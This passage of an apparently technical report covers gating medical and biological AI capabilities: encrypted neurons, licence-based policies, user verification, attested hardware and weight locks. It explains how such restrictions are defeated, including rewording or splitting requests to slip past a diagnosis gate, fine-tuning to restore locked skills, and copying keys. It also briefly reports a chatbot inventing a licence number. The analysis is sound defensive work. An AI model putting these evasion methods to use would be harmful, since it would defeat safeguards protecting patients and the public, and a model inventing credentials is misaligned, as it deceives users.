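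A single policy for "diagnosis" can't comply with all these laws unless it includes the deployer's state or country as an attribute. The developer would also have to keep the policy up to date.

### Three licences behind one attribute

"Licence = True" could refer to a person, a facility or a product, and each licence answers a different question.

| Who or what holds it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
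|---|---|---|
| A person, such as a physician | This individual may do certain clinical work | Whether the workplace and the software are suitable |
| A facility, such as a hospital | This organisation may provide certain care | Who is typing the question |
| A product, such as diagnostic software | This function may be sold for a stated use | Whether the buyer and user are qualified |

Wang and colleagues' example appears to mean the facility's licence, because the hospital is the deployer that receives the key. But a licensed hospital also employs clerks and cleaners, who are not qualified to diagnose, while a licensed physician who works from a small office is qualified but fails the test "Institution = Hospital". Product authorisation is separate from both the facility's and the professional's licence, and in Utah a waiver replaced the professional's licence.

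Personal licences also vary in scope. The FDA's definition of a health care professional covers anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, and its examples include physicians, nurses, pharmacists, dentists and speech-language pathologists. The definition suits a rule about who can review a recommendation, but using it to control access to differential diagnosis would admit many people whose licences don't allow them to diagnose most diseases.

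### A policy for four parties and three tasks

The following policy is an illustration and doesn't restate any state's law. It uses six yes-or-no attributes:

- F: the facility has a valid licence for this kind of care.
- P: the user is a physician with a valid licence.
- N: the user is a nurse with a valid licence.
- R: the nurse's licence allows prescribing.
- S: the user is a medical student on a supervised course.
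- V: a licensed supervisor is reviewing the student's work.

The rules are then

General health information: no condition

Differential diagnosis: F AND (P OR N OR (S AND V))

Treatment recommendation: F AND (P OR (N AND R) OR (S AND V))

For people using the model through a licensed facility, they give these permissions.

| Party | General health information | Differential diagnosis | Treatment recommendation |
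|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed physician | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nurse | Allowed | Allowed | Only if licensed to prescribe |
| Medical student | Allowed | Only with a supervisor | Only with a supervisor |
| Patient | Allowed | Barred | Barred |

Several entries are debatable. Letting every nurse see a list of possible diagnoses assumes that seeing the list is different from making a diagnosis. This matches the FDA's view of such lists as support for a professional's judgement. A stricter hospital could show the list only to nurses whose licence covers diagnosis. Students need to practise on invented cases when no supervisor is present, but the model can't reliably tell an invented patient from a real one.

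The patient's row is the hardest to defend. If a patient describes crushing chest pain and shortness of breath, the model should tell them to call an ambulance, which requires it to recognise a possible heart attack. That is a diagnostic judgement, so "barred" can't mean that the model has lost the skill. The hospital would need a gate that withholds the list of diagnoses but still lets urgent warnings through.

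The attributes also need to be checked in different places. The developer can check F before it issues a decryption key. Only the hospital knows who is logged in and whether a supervisor is present, so its software has to check the other five. Where the law treats a function as a medical device, both rules must also require that the product is authorised for that use. The developer could check this once for each country rather than for each user.

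### An emergency, a remote clinic and a lapsed licence

The policy would deny a treatment recommendation to a nurse who can't prescribe, even if the nurse is alone at night with a patient whose condition is getting worse. Hospital record systems face a similar problem when a clinician urgently needs a record that their role doesn't normally let them open. Many offer an override known as "breaking the glass". The clinician gives a reason, the system opens the record for a limited time and logs the event, and someone reviews the access afterwards.

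A hospital could add the same override to a run-time gate, as (normal rule) OR (licensed clinician AND declared emergency). The override works less well with encrypted parameters. If the hospital's machine already stores the override key, the hospital has the capability all the time, but if the developer has to send the key, a network failure could block it during an emergency. The developer should therefore give the hospital every capability its emergency staff may need, and let the hospital control the override.

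Opening a patient's record also differs from asking a model, because the record usually contains what other clinicians observed, whereas a model may produce a fluent recommendation that is wrong. The FDA warns that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure, so it doesn't accept that a clinician can properly review software meant for urgent decisions. A refusal may do the most harm in an emergency, but a wrong answer is also least likely to be caught then. The override should open only functions tested for urgent use, show the findings behind the recommendation, and contact a physician at the same time.

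The remote clinic has a registered nurse and a physician who visits once a month. It gets no access under the original rule because it isn't a hospital. Legal categories may not help, since California defines a "health facility" as a place that admits patients for 24 hours or longer. AB 1979 had to name clinics, physicians' offices and group practices separately. In the policy above, F covers any facility licensed for the care it provides, so the nurse gets a differential diagnosis but no treatment recommendation.

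The clinic could fill the gap with a physician who reviews cases by telephone or video. The treatment rule would then also allow N AND (remote physician approves). If the clinic has only an unlicensed health worker, the policy denies both clinical tasks, and California's July draft would have prohibited much of that use anyway. In a place with no other care, the patient may then get no diagnosis.

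A yes-or-no licence attribute doesn't distinguish a physician who renewed a day late from one whom a medical board has suspended for harming patients, so the policy should have separate categories for active, recently expired and suspended licences. A hospital might allow differential diagnosis for a few days after an administrative lapse, with a second physician approving each decision, and end access immediately after a suspension. Access to the model doesn't determine whether the physician may legally keep treating patients.

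If the hospital's own licence lapses, cutting off the model affects every clinician and patient there. A planned transfer of care would be safer than an automatic shutdown. In both cases, the gate has to be updated promptly, which depends on whoever checks the register.

### Weighing wrongful access against wrongful denial

A policy can fail by admitting someone it should have barred or by refusing someone it should have helped. Suppose a correct answer does a user an amount of good b, a wrong one does an amount of harm h, and the model is right with probability q. Access does more good than harm if

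q × b > (1 − q) × h, or q > h ÷ (b + h)

If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model has to be right more than 5/6 of the time, or about 83%, to do more good than harm. If a physician catches half of the errors before they do harm, the threshold falls to 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same model might suit a physician and not a patient.

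The benefit also depends on what the user would do without the model. It may be small for a patient who can see a doctor that afternoon and large for the nurse in the remote clinic, so the user with the weakest credentials can have the strongest reason for access.

The value of q is hard to obtain from published scores. HealthBench grades whole replies against criteria written by physicians, so the 57.6% that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b isn't the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Even a good diagnostic score would leave out the user's effect on the result. A patient may omit the decisive symptom or misread the reply, and a physician may notice an error or be misled by it.

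There is evidence that the last of these happens. The California analysis cites a 2023 study in which carefully designed AI slightly improved clinicians' diagnoses of certain disorders, but a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy from 73% to 62%. A valid licence therefore reduces the risk of a bad answer less than the policy table implies, and hospitals need to test the model as well as check the user.

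Wrongful denials are harder to count than harmful answers. An investigator can read the transcript of a harmful answer, as in Pennsylvania, but a refusal leaves at most a log entry, and nobody knows whether an answer would have changed the patient's care. A hospital that investigates only bad answers will tend to tighten its gate even if refusals do more harm, so it should also follow up a sample of refusals.

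### What a test of a diagnosis gate should measure

The evaluation should be based on patient cases with confirmed diagnoses, including rare diseases and cases where the right response is to ask for another test. Evaluators can record how often the model lists the correct condition first and how often it lists it among the first five, with and without the gate. They should use cases that were not used to choose the neurons, adapters or settings.

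Each barred case also needs disguised versions. The evaluator could ask about the symptoms without mentioning a patient, present the case as an exam question or story, or spread the findings over several messages. If the model names the correct disease in 5% of direct requests but 70% of disguised ones, the gate has not removed the model's ability to diagnose and mostly blocks requests that are worded directly.

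Permitted tasks should be tested just as directly, including general health information, dose calculations, urgent warnings and diagnosis by authorised users. For a patient, the most important result may be whether the model still recognises an emergency after the gate has withheld the diagnosis.

Evaluators should test access decisions on a separate set of requests with agreed answers, covering every party and task in the policy table as well as overrides, remote supervision and different kinds of lapse. They should report wrongful access and wrongful denial separately, because overall accuracy can hide either one. If 100 of 10,000 requests come from people without permission, a gate that admits everyone is right 99% of the time but stops none of the 100.

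Rare failures take many trials to detect. If a gate wrongly refuses none of 300 emergency requests, the true rate of wrongful refusal could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A busy hospital might see 300 emergencies in a few days.

Finally, the test should include people. Researchers could randomly assign nurses, students and lay volunteers to work through realistic cases with the full model, the gated model or no model, then compare how often each group chose a safe next step. The group without a model is essential because it shows what users would do if they were denied the model's help.

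## Who verifies the role and the licence?

CP-ABE can't verify the attributes in a key, so access control for a task is only as reliable as the check made before the authority issues the key.

Under the rule (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True), a fact about the hospital passes through several hands before it unlocks anything.

1. A health regulator licenses the hospital and enters it in a register.
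2. Someone applies for a key on the hospital's behalf.
3. The authority that issues keys looks up the register entry. It also checks that the applicant works for that hospital and may act for it.
4. The authority issues a private key with both attributes, and the hospital's software uses it to decrypt the Health neurons.

Checking the applicant is the harder part of step 3. Many registers are public, so anyone can copy a real hospital's name and licence number.

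Verifying a physician's licence takes several steps. The medical register shows that the physician may practise, the employer links that entry to a staff member and a login, and the hospital's software checks the login at each request. The developer sees none of these steps, so it relies on the hospital's personnel office as much as on the medical regulator.

### What a central issuer can see and do

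In SecNeuron, the developer issues the keys. It learns who every deployer is and which attributes each one has, but not what they ask the model. The developer can refuse a qualified hospital or give a key to a favoured customer that doesn't qualify, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

The issuer can also make itself a key for any task. This hardly matters when the issuer is the developer, which already has the unencrypted model. But if one medical regulator held the master key for many developers' models, a thief who copied that key could unlock every restricted task in all of them.

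Multi-authority attribute-based encryption splits verification among several authorities. Each has its own master key and vouches only for attributes it knows about, so a hospital regulator might certify institutions while a medical board certifies physicians. In 2011, Allison Lewko and Brent Waters published a scheme in which anyone can become an authority and no one holds a key that decrypts everything.

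The main problem for Lewko and Waters was collusion. In ordinary CP-ABE, the single authority ties a deployer's attributes together with a random number, but independent authorities share no such number. They derive one from the deployer's public identifier, which could be a company registration number. The sender then splits two values, the secret and zero, along the policy tree.

Suppose the secret is 7, with shares of 12 and 17, and the shares of zero are 3 and 6. A deployer whose identifier gives the number 5 gets these values (which the real scheme hides in exponents):

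First attribute: 12 + 5 × 3 = 27

Second attribute: 17 + 5 × 6 = 47

Combined: 2 × 27 − 47 = 7

The shares of zero cancel because both attributes use the same multiplier. If the second attribute came from another deployer, whose identifier gives a multiplier of 4, its value would be 17 + 4 × 6 = 41, and the combination would be 13, which is useless.

With an AND policy over attributes from two authorities, neither authority can unlock the task alone. This would add little to the hospital rule, since the same regulator probably decides both what counts as a hospital and whether it has a licence. Each regulator would also have to run a key service and guard a master key, which is a lot to ask of an office that may now only maintain a searchable list. Because all the authorities use the same identifier for a deployer, they could also compare records and build a full profile of it.

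Verifiable digital credentials would probably be easier to introduce. The regulator gives the hospital a credential, which is a signed statement such as "this hospital holds a licence until 30 June". The key issuer can check the signature with the regulator's public key without contacting the regulator, so the regulator needn't learn which models the hospital applies for. Some formats let the holder reveal only selected facts, so a physician could prove that a licence is valid without giving a date of birth. The regulator can also tie the credential to a secret on the holder's device, so that a copied file is useless by itself.

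However, a credential doesn't decrypt anything by itself. Someone still has to decide which regulators' signatures to trust, accept the credential, and issue the key.

### NTI's framework for biological tools

The most detailed plans for checking users come from biology, where the worry is that AI tools could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, sorts tools into four risk levels. At most levels, it sets stricter requirements for downloading a model than for using a hosted copy through an API, an interface for sending requests to the developer's machines.

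| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or gene sequences, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
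| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The developer establishes that a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or telephone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer makes a video call or checks government identification, then looks for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. To verify a specific project, it asks for documents such as a grant, or talks to a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature for risky sequences.

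Google DeepMind already restricts who can download the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but people who want the weights must show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

A deployer that receives the key to a locked task can run that task unobserved, just as if it had downloaded a separate model. Under NTI's reasoning, the key issuer should therefore apply the stricter requirements in the download column, even though the encrypted file is public.

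### Know your customer, for scientists

Banks must verify their customers' identity and watch for suspicious transactions. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose the same for hosted biological tools. They argue that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so the host should judge whether it can trust the user. The scheme has three tiers, all of which apply to every user.

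- **Vouching.** The researcher applies through their institution, which confirms their identity, role and purpose. The host accepts applications only from institutions it trusts and rejects anyone on government sanctions lists.
- **Output screening.** The host compares the tool's designs with known pathogens. A researcher working on influenza vaccines would be expected to produce virus-like proteins. The same output from someone who had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes would prompt a review.
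- **Monitoring over time.** The host looks for patterns that don't fit the declared research, and a person decides whether to suspend access.

An institution that repeatedly vouches for offenders can lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share a list of the people and institutions they have excluded.

Carter and Butchello leave the checking to developers or hosting platforms, which would have to judge many strangers. An employer is better placed to confirm a role, since it has met the applicant and can see their work, but it has an interest in getting its staff approved. Neither proposal includes a trial of how many impostors its checks would catch.

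### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask applicants to show

Both companies already restrict their hosted models by task. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Fable 5 routes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and said it was working on trusted access for biologists. Its most developed programme covers cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills used to find and fix a vulnerability also help an attacker exploit it. Users approved for that programme are still subject to the biology safeguards.

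The table combines the requirements in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's description of its equivalent, Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; for organisations, also a registration number and basic account security |
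| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also background checks, tighter security and evidence of professional standing, such as a testing accreditation |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Also authority to test critical systems such as power grids, and work that the previous tier doesn't allow |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, proof of identity and age, a paid plan and a hardware security key; for organisations, their security work and intended use |
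| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and a purpose that fits the institution's mission |

Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants users of its specialised life-science models to have strong security and governance controls and to do work that improves human health.

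The checks get stricter as the risk rises, as in NTI's framework. As in the know-your-customer proposal, the provider approves an organisation, which then chooses the people who get access. At companies approved by Anthropic, an administrator assigns access by role or workspace, to at most 75 people for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Several requirements rely on the applicant's word. Organisations attest to their own security controls, and OpenAI's biology applicants warrant that they have controls against dishonest insiders. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its cybersecurity checks to prevent all misuse.

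### A false credential and a dishonest employee

A forger can't make a CP-ABE key without the master key, so it is easier to deceive the person who reviews the application. Looking up a licence number will expose an invented one, like the number the Character.AI chatbot gave the Pennsylvania investigator, but not a real number that belongs to somebody else. Anthropic asks for links to public registries, says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and checks that the name on the evidence matches the applicant's. A photo ID and a live selfie then connect the name to a person.

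Borrowed credentials need a different defence. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy to another device. This stops a thief who has only the password, though the owner could still lend the security key to a friend. SecNeuron's private key is an ordinary file, so a hospital employee could email it to someone else.

That employee may have passed every check. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control system fully solves the insider problem and that careful misuse over a long period is hard to detect. OpenAI's biology terms require the institution to have a channel for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These measures help if the institution is honest, but Feldman and colleagues accept that a state could set up a front institution to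 vouch for its own agents.

A hosted service has another chance to catch such people because it can see their requests. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reports a case where Anthropic blocked users because of what they were doing with the model. A developer that had given the same scientists a decryption key would not have seen how they used the model.

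### A foreign licence and no institution

A hospital licensed in Kenya may be as well run as one in California, but a developer that consults only American registers will reject it. The developer could accept more regulators by joining them with OR gates, and multi-authority encryption would let each regulator issue its own attribute. However, each added regulator increases the risk of misuse, because one careless or corrupt regulator can unlock the task for anybody. If 50 regulators each had a 1% chance of failing this way in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Requiring a second attribute from an independent authority would reduce the risk but create more paperwork for honest hospitals.

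A provider that can't verify an attribute may have to refuse everybody. Days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, the United States blocked foreign users from both models. According to Techzine, Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Location can also exclude a user before any check begins. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

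A researcher with no institution has nobody to vouch for them. Feldman and colleagues would let a university sponsor such a person and take responsibility for their conduct. They add that a refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. This seems unfair, because a university that gains nothing from sponsoring a stranger has good reason to refuse even if it sees no risk in them. Feldman and colleagues also doubt that people outside institutions need tools capable of designing pandemic agents. That argument is more persuasive for those tools than for clinical diagnosis, where the person outside an institution may be a nurse at a remote clinic.

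NTI's framework is more flexible and accepts "a reasonable explanation" when the usual evidence is missing. Both companies admit individuals to their lowest cybersecurity tier but reserve the higher ones for organisations.

### Privacy, delay and exclusion

Verification creates new sensitive records. Techzine notes that Anthropic may store a scan of a user's ID, a photo or video and a template of their facial geometry. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Verifiable credentials could reduce what applicants reveal, but none of these programmes lists them as an option.

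Monitoring adds to the problem. Anthropic requires data retention in its cybersecurity programme unless an organisation has an exemption, and it plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. A hospital that downloaded a model to keep patient records on its own machines would object to sending its logs to the developer.

In response to complaints about delay, Feldman and colleagues argue that researchers already seek approval for laboratory work, so one more request is a small burden. Whether it is small depends on how long the answer takes. Anthropic aims to decide in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. At OpenAI, support staff can neither overturn nor explain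 a failed identity check. Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to each host, although both matter a great deal to applicants who are wrongly rejected.

Carter and Butchello take exclusion more seriously, acknowledging that measures of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their remedies include published criteria, human judgement in place of purely automated checks, and subsidised hosting. They also argue that a hosted copy is easier to use than a download for people without powerful computers or technical staff. Anthropic similarly lets small security firms without an accreditation qualify for Red Team Access if they have a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

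Verification is also difficult for small developers. Checking an email address is easy, but NTI's two highest levels require trained staff for as long as the tool is available, and an academic laboratory may not have them. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that would check users for many developers. An issuer of decryption keys would also suit this role.

### What carries over to downloaded weights

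Every step before access is granted can also work for open-weight models. A developer can check the register, ask for an institution's endorsement, verify the applicant and require a signed contract before it issues a key. NTI's framework adds licence terms for downloads, which at the two highest risk levels should forbid any further sharing.

Most checks after verification depend on the developer hosting the model. If a hospital runs its own copy, the developer can't screen the outputs, count the users or notice a pattern in their questions. It also can't easily undo a mistake. When OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts, but a hospital that had received a decryption key in error could keep what it had unlocked. Feldman and colleagues conclude that their framework can't apply to open models, and that developers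 should keep the tools it covers on hosted services.

A hospital can partly substitute for a host such as OpenAI or Anthropic by running the model for its own staff and logging and reviewing their use. The developer can make independent audits of those logs a condition of the key. These audits could catch a dishonest clerk, but a dishonest hospital could evade them by running a second copy of the model with logging turned off.

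## Does the restriction last once the weights have been delivered?

Suppose a licensed hospital has decrypted a model's Health neurons, while the Code neurons, which it has no permission to use, remain locked. The developer would like to promise that the hospital can't unlock the Code neurons or train the model to code again without them. It would also like to promise that the hospital can't keep using the Health neurons after its licence lapses or pass them on to an unlicensed firm.

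Encryption protects only the neurons the hospital was never allowed to open. Once decrypted, the Health neurons keep working after the licence lapses, and anyone who can read the hospital's disk can copy them. CP-ABE policies can compare numbers, so a developer could set an expiry date by requiring a key that is valid beyond that date, but this would affect only files the hospital hasn't yet opened.

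A deployer that is permitted to use Health in March and Code in June can also keep both sets of neurons, even if it never had both permissions at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that a household device could use SecNeuron to switch off some tasks in a "child mode". That works if the device's software deletes the decrypted neurons and the child can't stop it. A hospital controls its own software, so it can keep the decrypted neurons.

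### Guessing a key and retraining a skill

A hospital that wants to write software can take the model it has already decrypted, add new neurons if necessary, and train it on public source code. It doesn't need the original neurons, which it could recover without a key only by searching the 2¹²⁸ possibilities that Wang and colleagues cite.

The computation needed for this training does not depend on the key, even though doubling the key's length would square the number of guesses needed to find it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of code would take 6 × 6.7 billion × 100 million, or about 4 × 10¹⁸, operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under three hours.

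SecNeuron's evaluation tests only the model as delivered, so it doesn't show whether 100 million tokens would be enough. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and that the greatest resistance that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps.

SecNeuron might resist fine-tuning better than methods that adjust neurons, because it withholds them instead. But it might do worse than GRAM, which recovered little in its fine-tuning test. SecNeuron's model did learn to code, and the hospital keeps every neuron that Code shares with Health. A good test would fine-tune the locked model on increasing amounts of code and compare it with a similar model that had never been trained on code. If the locked model needed only a tenth as much data to reach the same skill, it would still have most of the advantage from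 its earlier training.

Some deployers could get around the restriction without training anything. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant textbook or scientific paper.

### Keeping the key inside protected hardware

A developer can avoid handing over readable weights by requiring the hospital to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that data outside the processor is always encrypted, so an administrator who copies the machine's memory can't read it. The TEE destroys its keys when it shuts down. Companies mostly use TEEs to hide a customer's data from a cloud provider. Here, a TEE would also hide the developer's weights from the hospital that owns the machine.

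The developer needs proof that the hospital is really using such an environment, with software that won't leak the weights. Remote attestation provides it.

1. During start-up, the platform measures its firmware, operating system, configuration, model-serving software and graphics processor (GPU). A measurement is a short cryptographic identifier that changes if the software does.
2. The serving software asks a key broker for the model's key, and the broker sends back a random challenge that it will accept only once.
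3. The hardware signs the measurements, the challenge and a temporary public key. The signature depends on secret keys that the manufacturer built into the chips.
4. The broker checks the signatures, makes sure that nobody has revoked the hardware's certificates, and compares the measurements with an approved list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so only the software that passed the check can read it.

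The challenge stops the hospital from replaying an old proof, and the temporary key stops it from passing along another machine's proof to get the model's key for itself.

For this to work, the hospital has to provide the components listed in NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*: a measured virtual machine, a processor and GPU that both support confidential computing, a service that verifies the evidence, a key-management service, and logs that don't expose what the model processed. A hospital with older servers might have to replace them. Its administrators would also give up some control. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, they run the machines and networks but can't see the unencrypted weights, the model's keys or the contents of its memory.

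Updates also become harder. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* warns that changes to the software can alter the evidence and therefore the decision to release the key. A hospital that installs an urgent security patch may find that its model won't start until someone approves the new measurement.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this procedure in September 2026. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the standard in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest identifies the model's weights and lists the approved serving software and the hardware evidence the broker must receive. The developer and a custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign it. The broker stores the identity of the trusted manifest, so a deployer can't substitute a more permissive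 one.

Access can also expire. The serving software must renew its authorisation at set intervals, or stop answering and wipe its key. With a 24-hour interval, for example, a hospital that lost its licence would lose the model within a day of the custodian learning about it. A hospital in good standing would also lose the model if its network failed for more than a day. A longer interval would protect against outages but delay revocation. The software also needs a clock that the hospital can't set back.

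The standard is at an early stage. In Siddique's demonstration, the broker released a key to the approved software and refused it when the measurement changed, but the evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that all 91 public test cases test the protocol's logic in the same artificial way and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds.

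Two limits would remain even if the software were finished. Attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe, so if the approved software has a function that exports the weights, attestation won't stop it. A broker also can't distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware. These attacks matter more here than in a commercial cloud because the hospital keeps the machine on site and can open the case.

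The manifest controls whether a machine may run a model, but not which tasks the model may perform. A developer could combine it with SecNeuron. Wang and colleagues propose storing all the keys and the partly decrypted model in a TEE, which would stop a deployer from collecting neurons over several periods of permission. The developer could also include a run-time gate, such as LOCKET's refusal adapters, in the approved software. The hospital could normally remove the adapters, but here doing so would change the measurement and the broker would withhold the key. No published work has tested either combination.

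Hardware doesn't stop a hospital from sharing what the model produces. The hospital could let an unlicensed firm send questions to its server, or it could use the answers to train another model.

### A permission for every question

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) goes further than expiring access and requires permission each time someone uses the model. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. The paper gives the example of a medical institution that runs a diagnostic model on its own patient data while still paying the model's creator.

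For each question x, the hospital computes h(x), a cryptographic stand-in for the question, and sends it to the owner. The owner uses a secret key k to calculate a token:

p = σ(h(x), k)

The hospital then gives the model both x and p. The model answers almost as well as the original if the token is valid for that question, and badly if it isn't. The patient's details stay in the hospital, though the owner learns how often the hospital uses the model. To revoke access, the owner only has to stop issuing tokens.

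The difficulty is making the model depend on the token. If the developer only added a line of software that checks the token before the model answers, the hospital could delete it. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin them. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the model. This kind of obfuscation scrambles a program so thoroughly that reading it doesn't reveal how it works. Known versions are far too slow for a large language model, and they expect the full design to take years of research.

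Even a perfect check would not protect the model indefinitely, because each authorised answer is also a training example. Cheng and colleagues show that an attacker can learn to imitate the model from N answers if

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the family of functions that the model belongs to, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving ε requires four times as many answers. The formula doesn't include the computation needed to learn from the answers, which could be enormous, but it gives the owner a reason to limit how many questions each deployer may ask. A busy hospital could reach such a limit through ordinary use.

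The version that exists today, OML 1.0, is much weaker. It gives the model a fingerprint, such as a distinctive reply to a secret prompt, and uses financial penalties to discourage unauthorised use. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security", because the owner acts after the violation. The owner could catch a company that sells public access to a stolen copy by sending the secret prompt to its service, but it would be much harder to catch a hospital that quietly kept its copy after its licence lapsed.

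### Protecting only part of the model

A hospital may want to fine-tune a model on its own records, which it can't easily do if the whole model is sealed in protected hardware. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called SOLID, in which a few layers run in the protected hardware and the hospital can change the rest.

The choice of layers affects how easily an attacker can copy the model. Earlier work on small models had protected only the output layer. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could query the model many times and use the results to train a replacement for the hidden layer, producing a working copy of the whole model. Protecting the same number of layers at the bottom, where the model begins to process the text, made this attack harder and had about the same effect on customisation. One likely reason is that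 small errors in an imitation of an early layer grow as they pass through the later ones.

Hiding more layers gives stronger protection but leaves less of the model for the hospital to adapt. SOLID includes a measure for choosing how many layers to hide, and it balanced protection and adaptability better than the alternatives on five models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters.

SOLID protects a model against theft but does not restrict which tasks it can be used for, so a hospital with access to the secure layers can use every ability the model has. The method could still make resale harder, because a copied disk would lack the layers that the model needs to run.

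### Weights that are expensive to retrain

If the weights have to be readable, a developer can try to make them hard to change. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presents a lock that slows training on every subject. The lock greatly enlarges some of the values in a layer and adds a second layer that cancels the effect.

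A model with two weights shows how the lock works. Suppose the output is c × w × x, with c = 1 and w = 2. The lock changes c to 0.001 and w to 2,000, so the output is still 2x. For x = 1, adding 0.01 to c raised the output by 0.02 before the change and raises it by 20 afterward. The training software has to take steps a thousand times smaller to avoid large jumps in the output, which makes learning extremely slow.

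Someone who understands the trick can multiply the weights together, get 2 again, and train normally. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. For a broad class of locks that slow training, including their own, an informed attacker can restore the original speed with only a linear increase in the model's size. They still see a use for such locks against accidental misuse. The workshop paper also compares them to digital rights management, where the law can forbid breaking a lock even if breaking it is easy.

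In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, published in May 2026, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple present a method called DLR-Lock. They replace every feed-forward part of a model with a stack of more than 140 thin layers that has about the same number of parameters. They train each stack to imitate the part it replaces, then train all the stacks together to imitate the original model. When the new model answers a question, the software can discard each layer's result as soon as the next layer has used it. Training needs those results again to calculate how to change the weights, so anyone who fine-tunes the new model has to store far more of them or calculate them again.

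The lock was tested by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text with and without it. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best result as the original needed to match it. It also used 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6, because it had to recalculate results. Reaching the same result therefore took at least 4.8 × 8/6 = 6.4 times as much compute with the lock. The locked model never matched the original's best result, and it failed to learn at all at the highest learning rate.

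A ratio of 6.4 would turn the three hours of retraining in the earlier example into about 18. This might discourage a curious employee, but it wouldn't stop a company that wanted the capability. Sakamoto and colleagues exclude attackers with the resources to train a comparable model from scratch or from the locked model's answers. They also acknowledge that someone could convert the thin layers back into ordinary ones and give the result to everybody else. The conversion requires about the same resources as the original locking, but only one person has to do it.

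The lock makes the model less accurate and slower for ordinary users too. The locked model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, although the loss was smaller when Sakamoto and colleagues locked models using the same data they had trained them on. With specially written software, an 8-billion-parameter version took 22% longer to read passages of 32,768 tokens and more than twice as long to read passages of 1,024, so a hospital that mostly asks short questions would notice the delay. Using 17 thicker layers in each stack reduces the delay to between 2% and 9%, but also weakens the lock.

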